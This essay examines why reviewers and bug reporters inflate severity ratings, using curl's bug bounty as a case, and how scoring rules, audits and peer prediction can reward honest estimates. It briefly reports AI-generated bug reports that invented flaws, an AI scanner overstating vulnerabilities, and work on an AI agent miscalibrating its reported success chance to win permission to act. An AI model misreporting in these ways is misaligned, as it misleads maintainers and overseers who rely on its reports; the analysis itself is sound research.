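Stenberg's *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) quotes the staff's reply to him that they had very little information about the flaw. When information is missing, their policy is to assume the worst case so as not to understate the severity. It isn't clear that this counts as severity inflation, because the staff may have had no firm belief to exaggerate. They reported how bad the flaw could be, so the 9.8 misled people who read it as an estimate of how bad the flaw was. Still, the policy resembles the blame motive, since it treats a missed danger as worse than a false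 alarm.

Stenberg was judging a flaw in his own program, and software makers have reasons to understate severity. One reader replied to his first post that many flaws would never get a CVE entry if only software makers could file them. But others also judged this bug to be far below 9.8. Ubuntu's maintainers marked their system as unaffected, and a reader who appeared to work on Amazon's version of Linux reported that it had rated the bug 4.0. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, still refused to withdraw the entry.

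The person who requested the entry remains unknown, so a private motive is possible. A developer on the Linux kernel's security list, also replying to Stenberg, wrote that some people want a CVE entry mainly for their CV. The same developer pointed to a talk about company programmers who sometimes have to present an ordinary bug as a security issue before a manager will let them add the fix to older versions. These programmers are inflating severity, though they may well see it as a service to their users. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the exchange counted cases.

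### Paying by severity

Bug bounties add a financial motive. Companies and open-source projects pay outsiders who report security flaws, and they generally pay more for more severe flaws.

Higher rewards can bring in better work. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws, after leaving them largely unchanged since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied 957 flaws that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024, and compared the trend with the trend in Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. People found more high-value flaws after the increase. Experienced researchers shifted to more valuable targets, and skilled newcomers joined.

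The study provides little evidence about exaggeration, because it counts only confirmed flaws, after Google's engineers have removed duplicates and ordinary bugs. Most reports never lead to a confirmed bug. Reporters could have doubled their false claims after the increase without affecting these results. Google's engineers also decide the size of each reward, and they can reduce it if the report is poor or the attack would work only under narrow conditions. This makes exaggeration less profitable, but Google has to check the reports.

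A small project may not be able to do that work. curl's bounty paid from 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw to 10,000 for a critical one. "That's why every report is labeled critical," Stenberg told a conference audience (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Suppose there is a 5% chance that an overworked team will accept a reporter's claim that a low-severity flaw is critical. An honest report earns 500 dollars, while the false claim earns 975 on average, because the team still pays 500 when it corrects the label. The reporter therefore loses nothing by exaggerating, as with Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues' gatekeeper.

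From 2019, curl's bug bounty led to 87 confirmed flaws and paid out just over 100,000 dollars. The average of about 1,150 dollars per flaw suggests that the team did not often accept inflated claims, but reading them took time. More than 15% of reports had once described real security flaws, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the rest were AI-generated, and some were made up, such as a detailed attack on a function that did not exist in curl. When he announced the end of the bounty, Stenberg also complained of people who tried to "twist whatever they find" into a critical vulnerability. The rewards stopped at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

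Money can't be the whole explanation. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted curl's programme, showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Reputation didn't keep reporters honest either. HackerOne keeps reputation scores, but Stenberg found them too weak to help. According to Brockmeier, he noted that a banned reporter could open another account the next day. A penalty like the one in the simulation would face the same problem.

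The months after the bounty ended are a poor test of whether money had caused the exaggeration. In early February Stenberg saw little change, and later that month he wrote that reports had largely stopped coming. By then, though, the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and by May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports confirmed as flaws back at about 15 to 16%. The end of the bounty may have driven away some people who invented flaws. But AI tools were improving over the same months, and maintainers of other projects noticed better reports too.

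The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. It had tried to limit false claims by paying only after a project's maintainers had confirmed and fixed a flaw and published a severity rating. HackerOne (2026), which ran the fund, explained that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and did not mention exaggeration. The project behind Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, then suspended its own rewards. Its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* gives the loss of this money as the reason. The pause is therefore evidence that projects were overloaded, not that reporters were lying.

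### Real bugs, overstated

By April 2026, invented flaws were no longer curl's main problem. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg describing a "plain security report tsunami" in which many of the reports were very good. That month, in the weekly note *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven new reports, of which the team confirmed one. He wrote that reports were generally of high quality but still tended to describe what the team calls "just bugs", real faults that don't affect security. Several recent ones had turned out to be about unclear documentation.

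A larger batch arrived in November, after curl joined a free service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open-source software for flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes what the team made of the 45 security vulnerabilities in the first report:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scan found real faults in 41 of 45 cases, but the team considered only five of them security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. "Just bugs" made up 80% of the reports, compared with about 43% earlier in the year.

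This overstatement is unusual because the scanner's report rated 44 of the findings as low severity and one as medium, so almost none could have been rated lower and still counted as vulnerabilities. There was also no bounty to win. An honest error about which bugs are vulnerabilities would explain the result without any strategy, and Stenberg says that human reporters also find this distinction hard to make. The team had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity flaw, so it might have accepted more of the same findings a year earlier. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) found a similar tendency in AI-assisted bug hunting, where AI agents told to attack each claim lowered the CVSS score in eight of nine cases.

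Overstatement by people is harder to measure. In a post from October 2026, Stenberg reported that over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be less than high severity, but this doesn't show how the reporters had rated their own findings. He also called it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a flaw. That is one maintainer's impression, though he has handled over a thousand reports, and it differs sharply from the survey of engineers, where understatement was nearly as common as overstatement. A likely reason is that a company's tester sometimes wants to avoid conflict with developers or meet a release date, while an outsider looking for a reward or recognition gains nothing by understating a flaw.

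Recognition can still give reporters a reason to overstate severity when there is no bounty. In February 2026 a reporter asked MITRE to overrule curl's decision not to give a bug a CVE entry. The bug mattered only if a user connected to an address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow, and an attacker had already arranged for that address to work. MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times, then sided with curl in June. No bounty was at stake by then, but Stenberg declined to guess at the reporter's motive, and the reporter may have sincerely disagreed with curl.

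curl's answer has been to take the rating out of reporters' hands. The team sets one of four levels itself and publishes no CVSS scores. Since 26 October 2026 it has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can challenge either the claim or the team's verdict. The team can't save time by assuming that every report is exaggerated, however. In September an Anthropic employee had used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, rated it high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

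## Can reviewers be rewarded for accurate severity estimates?

An organisation can reward reviewers for accurate severity estimates if the estimates can be checked later, instead of taking ratings away from reporters as curl did. A reviewer can state the probability that a defect will cause an outage within 90 days, or estimate a measurable loss such as hours of downtime. A rating of "critical" can't be checked in this way, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a defect was critical even after they have seen the damage.

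Reviewers who state probabilities can report what they believe and no longer need to build caution into their ratings. If the team fears misses more than false alarms, it can act on a low probability.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score* for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. If Ana reports 0.6, her penalty is 0.16 if there is an outage and 0.36 if there isn't.

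A reviewer who believes the probability is *q* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on the reviewer's belief, so the report can't change it. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so reporting honestly is the single best choice. A reward formula with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. If Ana's belief is 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

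The gap must be squared. If the penalty were the gap itself, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.48 for honestly reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, so she would exaggerate. Squared error also works when reviewers estimate a measurable loss. The expected penalty is the squared gap between the report and the reviewer's average estimate, plus a variance that the report can't affect, so an honest report minimizes it.

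When a scale has several levels, the reviewer gives each level a probability. Suppose Ana says 60% minor, 30% serious and 10% catastrophic, and the defect turns out to be serious. The outcome counts as 1 for serious and 0 for the other two levels, so her probabilities are off by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, and the squares of these gaps add up to 0.86. This general form of the Brier score, which Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) use in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, is also strictly proper.

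However, it ignores the order of the levels. If a defect is catastrophic, a reviewer who was certain it was serious gets the same penalty, 2, as one who was certain it was minor. The team can fix this by scoring two yes-or-no questions, "is it at least serious?" and "is it catastrophic?", and adding the penalties. The reviewer who said "serious" then gets 1 and the one who said "minor" gets 2. Honest estimates still give the lowest expected total penalty because they give the lowest expected penalty on each question.

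The score also rewards investigation. A reviewer who thinks harm is 50% likely expects a penalty of 0.25. If a test would move that belief to either 20% or 80%, the expected penalty falls to 0.16, so the test is worth running if the reviewer would rather make the effort than take an extra penalty of 0.09. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that all proper scoring rules reward honest reports, but some are better than others at rewarding the effort of gathering evidence.

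### Why a cutoff brings exaggeration back

The proof assumes that reviewers care only about their scores. Suppose the team blocks any release with a stated probability of harm of 0.7 or more, and Ana, who believes 0.6, would benefit from a block. Reporting 0.7 raises her expected penalty by only 0.1² = 0.01. In general, if a block is worth *b* to her, each point of penalty costs her *w*, and she has to move her report by *d* to reach the cutoff, she gains by inflating whenever

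*b* > *wd*²

A reviewer gains by inflating her severity estimate if her belief is less than √(*b*/*w*) below the cutoff, where *b* is her benefit from crossing it and *w* is the weight on the squared-error penalty. With a weight of 1, any benefit above 0.01 is enough if her belief is 0.1 below the cutoff. Quadrupling the weight only halves the distance within which she gains by inflating. Zhou and colleagues, who prove this condition, point out that no finite weight removes the problem, because she receives the whole benefit as soon as she crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a small lie is proportional to the square of a small number.

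Averaging causes a lot of exaggeration elsewhere, but here it increases the penalty for exaggerating. If the mean of five reports is 0.02 below the cutoff, one reviewer has to move their own report by 0.1 to close the gap. For a reviewer whose report was honest, that reduces the reward by 0.01, compared with 0.0004 for a move of 0.02.

If the organisation knows how far reviewers will exaggerate, it can raise the cutoff to match. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show this for an AI agent that reports its chance of success and wants permission to act, and the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who wants a block. Suppose the team wants to block releases with at least a 0.4 probability of harm, *b* is 0.09 and *w* is 1. It sets the cutoff at 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.5 will report 0.7, losing 0.04 for the inaccuracy but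 gaining 0.09 from the block. One who believes it is 0.3 would lose 0.16 for the same gain, and so reports honestly. The team therefore blocks the releases it wanted to block, without needing to know how common each belief is.

The reports are still inflated, though. Everyone who believes something between 0.4 and 0.7 writes 0.7, so a manager can't tell these cases apart. The raised cutoff also works only for reviewers with that particular benefit. A reviewer who has nothing to gain and honestly reports 0.6 will fail to stop a release that the team wanted to stop. And if the benefit is above 0.36, no cutoff is high enough, because a reviewer who believes 0.4 would gain even by reporting 1.

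Exaggeration is easy to correct under a gentler rule, where the probability of a block equals the report. Every reviewer with this benefit then inflates by the same amount, *b*/(2*w*), except near the top of the scale. A manager can subtract that amount, which is 0.045 here. But a release with a 0.6 probability of harm goes ahead more than a third of the time under this rule. Lovén and Tarkoma prove more generally that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the rule that achieves it also gives some reviewers a reason to misreport.

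### Cancelling the benefit

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) keeps the cutoff and changes the payment. In its example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In Ana's case, the team deducts *b* from her pay whenever it blocks a release. The deduction cancels her benefit from the block, so her expected penalty is 0.25 for reporting 0.7 and 0.24 for reporting honestly.

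Boutilier proves that when the reviewer has a stake in the decision, only payments of this form make honesty optimal. The deduction can depend on the outcome as well as the decision, so in principle it could also offset the reviewer's fear of being blamed if a released defect later does harm.

The organisation has to know how much each decision is worth to the reviewer. A company that assigns extra engineers to urgent defects may have a fair idea, but a conference can hardly know how much a rival's rejection is worth to a referee, and the referee has no reason to reveal it. Boutilier shows that if the organisation knows each of these values to within a range of width *δ*, a reviewer can gain at most 2*δ* by lying, or *δ* if the organisation always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle.

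Even a small error in the deduction leaves considerable room to exaggerate. If the benefit is 0.09 and the team deducts 0.08, the remaining 0.01 still gives anyone within 0.1 of the cutoff a reason to exaggerate. The deduction cancels eight-ninths of the benefit but shrinks that distance by only two-thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. Boutilier argues that such lies change decisions only near the cutoff, where the organisation is almost indifferent between the two options if the cutoff is sensibly placed. He suggests a score that penalises misreports most steeply there.

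Deductions can also drive reviewers away. A fixed fee solves this without affecting honesty, since it doesn't depend on the report. But it may have to be as large as the reviewer's whole stake in the decision. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the organisation's, and notes that an employer can require forecasts from its staff. He also concludes that hiding the decision rule reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it.

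### When nobody sees what a blocked item would have done

Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the organisation decides. This is true of rain, which the mayor can observe wherever the ceremony is held, but if the team blocks a release, it never learns whether that release would have failed. If the team scores only what it releases, Ana has a reason to inflate even if she doesn't care about the decision. Honestly reporting 0.6 lets the release go ahead and gives her an expected penalty of 0.24, whereas reporting 0.7 blocks the release and avoids any penalty.

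*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert steers a company towards the worse investment. The current forecast gives solar power a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind power two-fifths. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast, but only for the investment it chooses. An honest expert would earn nothing, because the company would choose wind, where the expert agrees with the forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting solar's forecast.

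Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no strictly proper score exists if the reports fully determine the action. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended the analysis to decisions that involve chance and proved that a strictly proper score exists if every action has some chance of happening whatever the reviewer says. Their formula divides the score by the probability of the action the organisation takes, so rarely tested predictions count for more when they are tested.

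An audit applies the same idea to Ana's case. Suppose the team finds out the truth about a random 10% of blocked releases and multiplies the penalty by 10 for those releases. A report of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 0.24 for honesty. Without the multiplier, the expected penalty would be only 0.025, and she would inflate her report to avoid being tested. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) states that, in general, the expected score no longer depends on the probability of each action after this weighting.

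The organisation rarely has to choose at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that it can give the most promising action a high probability, and that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities if they trust that none is zero. Zhou and colleagues separate the audit from the decision by fixing the chance of an audit before anyone reports and including items that were not selected, so a reviewer can't escape scrutiny by changing the decision.

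### The price of rare audits

Rare audits keep the average penalty the same but make each penalty depend more on chance. The table shows the outcomes for a reviewer who honestly reports a 0.7 probability of harm for a blocked release.

| Chance of audit | Multiplier | Average penalty | Standard deviation | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4.9 |
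| 1% | 100 | 0.21 | 2.8 | 49 |

The proofs assume that reviewers care only about their average penalty. A reviewer who fears the largest penalty will move the report from 0.7 towards 0.5, where the penalty is the same whatever happens. The organisation may also be unable to collect a penalty of 49 from a reviewer whose usual bonus is far smaller, and capping the penalty would again weaken the incentive to report accurately.

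If auditing a blocked item means releasing it, the audit can harm the public. A team that blocks 200 items a year, 80% of them harmful, and releases a random 10% as audits would release 16 harmful items a year on average. The team would also be tempted to skip the most alarming items, and reviewers who expected this would know that their most extreme reports would not be checked. Testing blocked items in isolation or having an independent team investigate them is safer, provided it reveals the harm that a release would have caused.

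Such an investigation must also be independent of the report it checks, because an auditor who has read Ana's alarming description may judge the defect more serious as a result. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) calculates how much of this influence a payment scheme can tolerate. Suppose payments vary by at most 1 with the auditor's finding, and Ana's report can shift the probabilities of the possible findings by up to 5 percentage points. Ana has no incentive to exaggerate if honesty earns her more than her stake in the decision plus 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Larger payments can outweigh her stake but not her influence over the auditor, because they increase the gain from misleading the auditor in the same proportion. Assigning a random share of cases to auditors who haven't seen the report reduces that influence.

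An organisation that needs only the right decision can avoid random releases. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, an organisation can pay a single expert to recommend the action the organisation itself would prefer. With a cutoff of 0.7, it could pay Ana 0.7 if she recommends a release that proves harmless, charge her 0.3 if the release does harm, and pay nothing if she recommends a block. Recommending release is worth 0.7 − *q* to her on average, where *q* is the probability she assigns to harm. She expects to gain 0.1 if *q* is 0.6 and to lose 0.1 if *q* is 0.8.

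This payment is also harder to exploit than the Brier score. A benefit of 0.01 from a block tempts only reviewers within 0.01 of the cutoff, compared with 0.1 under the Brier score. But a recommendation to block doesn't reveal how severe the reviewer thinks the problem is.

On a panel, the other reviewers can create some of the uncertainty about the decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain technical conditions, a fixed decision rule can still make honest reporting strictly the best strategy if reviewers report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. Each reviewer then faces some chance of either decision. This helps less when a defect is so alarming that everyone expects a block.

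### Contests that reward extremes

Organisations often prefer to give the most accurate reviewer a prize instead of paying everyone by score. This is a serious mistake when there is only one yes-or-no question. Suppose three reviewers estimate the probability of harm at 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. The highest estimate wins if the harm occurs, and the lowest wins if it doesn't. The middle reviewer cannot win, however well founded their estimate is. By reporting 0.66 instead, they would win whenever the harm occurs, which they think is 60% likely. The others then have a reason to report more extreme estimates too.

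A contest can even lead reviewers to report the opposite of what they believe. Suppose Ana thinks a defect has a 0.6 probability of causing harm, and she has two rivals, who write 0.5 and 1. If she writes 0.6, she can't win, because one rival is closer if the harm occurs and the other is closer if it doesn't. If she writes 1, she shares the prize whenever the harm occurs, which is worth 30% of the prize on average. If she writes 0.4, she wins the whole prize whenever the defect is harmless, which she thinks is 40% likely. Her best choice is therefore to report that harm is unlikely, although she believes it is likely. In 2007, Casey Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed how competition distorts forecasts. A prize for the best total over many questions weakens the incentive, but a reviewer who is behind near the end still has reason to gamble.

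A lottery can keep the single prize and restore honesty. Let each reviewer's score be 1 minus the Brier penalty, and with *n* reviewers let each one's chance of winning be

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/*n*

Suppose Ana and two colleagues report 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the harm occurs. Their scores are 0.84, 0.75 and 0.51, and their chances of winning are about 40%, 36% and 24%. Ana can't change her colleagues' scores, so her best strategy is to maximise her own expected score by reporting her true estimate. A drawback of this method is that the best reviewer often loses.

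### Weights based on track record

An organisation may instead reward accuracy with influence, giving more weight to reviewers who have been right before. The formula for updating the weights then acts as a scoring rule for reviewers who want influence, as Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers recognised in a 2017 study of selfish experts. If a reviewer's weight falls in proportion to the absolute difference between report and outcome, a reviewer who believes the probability is 0.6 keeps the most weight on average by reporting 1.

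The Brier penalty doesn't always make honesty the best strategy for a reviewer who wants the highest expected weight. Multiplying the reviewer's old weight by 1 minus the penalty keeps honesty the best strategy. But multiplying it by *e* raised to minus the penalty means that a reviewer whose honest estimate is 0.6 does best to report about 0.68. The exponential formula rewards being very close to the outcome enough to justify some exaggeration.

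Even with a sound formula, a reviewer can gain influence by scoring accurately on cases they don't care about, then use it on one they do. Capping the weights limits the damage but also reduces the influence of reviewers who really are better.

Luo and colleagues let participants choose their own weights by betting on their predictions, in a scheme they designed for combining forecasts from language models. A participant who bets *v* receives

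*v* × (own score − baseline − *cv*)

The baseline depends only on the other participants' predictions and bets, and the constant *c* sets the penalty for large bets. Anyone who makes a positive bet does best by predicting honestly. The best bet is the participant's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2*c*, so people who expect to do worse than the others bet nothing and get no weight. In an older version without the *cv* term, the best bet was either nothing or the maximum.

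The guarantee again covers only participants who care solely about the payout. With *c* at 0.5, a reviewer who has no advantage but wants a release blocked loses only 0.02 on average by betting 0.2. As with inflation near a cutoff, the expected loss grows with the square of the distortion, so a reviewer can gain a little undeserved influence for a very small loss.

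## What can be done when the true severity is never observed?

The Brier score, the audits and the bets all compare a report with what happened, but some organisations never find out. Whether a paper's flaws are serious may remain a matter of opinion, and damage may take years to appear. The outcome may also depend on the reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member who can effectively veto a student and so always make the outcome match a negative rating. In such cases, an organisation can still compare reviewers with one another.

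### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a team pays two reviewers whenever they give a defect the same rating. Half of the defects are mild and half are grave, and the grave ones are hard to recognise. A careful reviewer sees a "minor" problem in 85% of mild defects and 45% of grave ones, and a "severe" problem in the rest. Overall, the reviewer sees a "minor" problem 65% of the time. These probabilities come from an example about product reviews by Miller and colleagues.

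Suppose Ana and a colleague are paid when their reports on a defect agree. Ana inspects the defect and sees a severe problem. The defect is now 79% likely to be grave, but there is a 54% chance that her colleague will see a minor problem, so she is more likely to be paid if she writes "minor". Paying for agreement therefore discourages the unusual warnings that the team most needs. A panel that writes "severe" every time without inspecting anything would also be paid in full, since its members always agree.

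### Scoring a prediction instead

In the *peer-prediction method* of Miller and colleagues, the organisation uses each report to predict another one and scores the prediction:

1. Ana and a colleague report separately.
2. The organisation uses Ana's report to calculate the probability that her colleague will write "severe". It is 46% if she wrote "severe" and 29% if she wrote "minor".
3. It compares this prediction with the colleague's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

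With the Brier score, Ana's penalties are as follows.

| Ana writes | Penalty if colleague writes "severe" | Penalty if colleague writes "minor" | Expected penalty if Ana saw "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe" | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| "Minor" | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Ana now does better by writing "severe", even though her colleague will probably disagree. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the organisation's probabilities and believe that her colleague is honest. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be her best reply to a dishonest colleague.

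If her colleague writes "severe" every time, Ana should too, because her penalty is 0.29 instead of 0.51. If her colleague always writes "minor", she should also write "minor", for a penalty of 0.08. The average penalty for honest reviewers is 0.22, so a pair who call everything minor do much better. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, with two reviewers, two possible ratings and a single item, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

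The incentive to be honest is also weak. Lying raises Ana's expected penalty by only 0.03 points. If a "severe" result is worth 100 euros to her and her report decides the result, each point must cost her more than 3,200 euros to keep her honest. At that rate, an honest reviewer's penalty for a single case could be about 270 to 1,640 euros, depending on what the colleague saw. And if the colleague also wants a "severe" result and always reports "severe", the penalty gives Ana another reason to exaggerate.

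Shnayder and colleagues state that peer prediction assumes reviewers care about the reports only because the reports affect their payments. It is therefore better suited to reviewers who might be lazy or reluctant to stand out than to reviewers who want a particular result.

### Asking reviewers what others will say

Miller and colleagues' method also requires the organisation to know how reviewers' observations are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid this requirement by asking the reviewers themselves or by using their reports on many similar items.

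Dražen Prelec took the first approach in 2004 with the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each reviewer gives a rating and predicts what share of the panel will give each rating. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards ratings that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted:

score for a rating = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the reviewers' predictions. Suppose a very large panel looks at a grave defect and 55% of the reviewers see a severe problem. Those reviewers predict that 46% of the panel will write "severe", and the others predict 29%. The geometric mean is about 37.5%, so writing "severe" earns ln(0.55/0.375), or 0.38, and writing "minor" earns −0.30. If the defect is mild, "severe" earns −0.73 and "minor" earns 0.22. Ana, who saw a severe problem and thinks the defect is 79% likely to be grave, expects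 0.15 for writing "severe" and −0.19 for writing "minor".

The method works because reviewers reasonably treat what they saw as evidence of what others saw. A reviewer who sees a severe problem expects more "severe" ratings than colleagues who don't see one, and so expects the panel as a whole to underestimate how many there will be.

The same comparison can help an organisation choose a final answer. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. The few who know this also know that most people will say Florida, so "Maine" can be more common than predicted even though it loses the vote. Prelec and others proposed choosing the answer whose share of the votes most exceeds its predicted share. If only a few reviewers examined the faulty part, this method could preserve their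 warning where a median would ignore it. But it also gives a reviewer who wants a "severe" result a new way to cheat, by predicting that hardly anyone will write "severe".

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that Prelec's guarantee requires infinitely many reviewers, though later versions work for small panels. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that organisations will adopt such methods, because filling in predictions is cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

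### Comparing agreement across items

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took the second approach in 2013. Ana earns a point if she and a colleague agree on an item they both reviewed. She loses a point if her rating of a second item matches the colleague's rating of a third. Neither knows in advance which items will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

Two reviewers who always write "severe" gain a point for agreeing on the same item and lose a point for agreeing on different items, so they earn nothing. Honest reviewers with the probabilities above agree 62.5% of the time on the same item and 54.5% of the time on different items, so they earn 0.08 points per item on average. The subtraction also removes the advantage of guessing the common answer. When Ana sees a severe problem, her colleague has a 46% chance of writing "severe" about the same defect, compared with 35% for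 an unrelated one. She therefore gains 0.11 points on average by writing "severe" and loses 0.11 by writing "minor".

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other pair of strategies brings reviewers as high a reward as honesty, except swapping the two labels throughout. Their proof covers scales with two ratings and assumes that when one reviewer sees a "severe" case, another is more likely to see it as severe too. Most severity scales have more than two levels, and when one reviewer sees a 1 out of 5, a colleague may be more likely to see a 2 as well as more likely to see a 1. Two reviewers can then get a higher reward than they would from honesty by agreeing to write 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2.

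To see how common this problem is, Shnayder and colleagues analysed 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition under which honesty earns the highest reward held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with four or five. Their solution, *correlated agreement*, counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. A 1 and a 2 may then count as a match, so there is no need to merge them. Under this rule, no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, and reporting without looking at the work earns strictly less.

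Even so, these methods may not stop a whole panel from inflating its scores. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 but no defect deserves a 5. If every reviewer adds one to every score, the same pairs of reports match, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment doesn't change. Shnayder and colleagues consider such relabelling unlikely because it takes coordination and earns nothing extra. But reviewers who all fear blame for missing a defect have a reason to inflate their scores, and may do so with little coordination.

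### Shared shortcuts and trusted checks

Reviewers can also coordinate on something easier to observe than severity. Gao and colleagues point out that students who grade essays can see length and grammar at a glance. Suppose half of all bug reports include a screenshot, regardless of severity. If reviewers write "severe" whenever they see one, they always agree on the same report and agree half the time on different reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method then pays them 0.5 per report, six times what it pays honest reviewers.

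Gao and colleagues prove that no method relying only on reviewers' reports can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, unless the distribution of the reviewers' observations is known. Honest reviewers can cause a similar problem when they make the same mistakes, because their agreement looks like accuracy.

Their alternative is to have a trusted grader check a random share of items. The organisation pays reviewers for matching the grader on those items and pays a flat fee for the rest. Suppose each point of Dasgupta and Ghosh's score is worth 100 euros, inspecting a defect takes effort worth 2 euros to the reviewer, and the grader is as accurate as a careful reviewer. On a checked item, careful work earns 8 euros on average and following the screenshot rule earns nothing. Checking 25% of items is therefore enough to make careful work worthwhile, whatever the other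 reviewers do.

Suppose the team replaces the flat fee with peer prediction. Honest reviewers earn 8 euros per item and spend 2, leaving 6. Reviewers who follow the screenshot rule earn 50 euros on each unchecked item. The panel does better by being honest only when the team checks at least 88% of items. In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, every method they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the probabilities needs at least as many checks as the flat fee does.

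Trusted checks also favour honesty when the whole panel wants the same result, because the reward for matching the grader doesn't depend on what other reviewers write. But that reward must outweigh whatever each reviewer gains from the result.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under such payments and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

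### Replies to the case for trusted checks

Shnayder and colleagues reply that a shortcut is not a threat if reviewers agree more, beyond chance, when they judge the intended quality than when they judge anything else. That may be true of obvious defects, but not of the serious ones in our example, which careful reviewers often miss.

Kong and Schoenebeck accept the problem and try to reward reviewers more for information that is harder to get. They assume that careful reviewers know what careless ones would say. For example, a student who has read an essay closely can report both its real quality and the grade that a quick look at the grammar would suggest. The organisation can then separate the two kinds of information and give a larger reward for the report of real quality. Some versions of the method require the organisation to know in advance which kinds of information are more valuable.

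Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) challenge the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle most directly, saying in *Spot Check Equivalence* that they "refute, or at least qualify" it. They simulated 50 reviewers who each rated 50 of 500 items and were paid according to how many other reviewers they outscored. Simply rewarding agreement was better at producing a moderate level of effort than checking 60% of the items against the truth. Correlated agreement did slightly less well than checking half of the items.

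This is good evidence that comparing reviewers can discourage laziness with few resources. But the simulated reviewers always reported what they saw, so the simulation leaves out severity inflation. Lazy reviewers also answered at random instead of following a shared shortcut, so it leaves out the main problem that Gao and colleagues raised. These omissions help explain why plain agreement did so well, even though it gives Ana a reason to hide a severe problem.

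### Tests with language models

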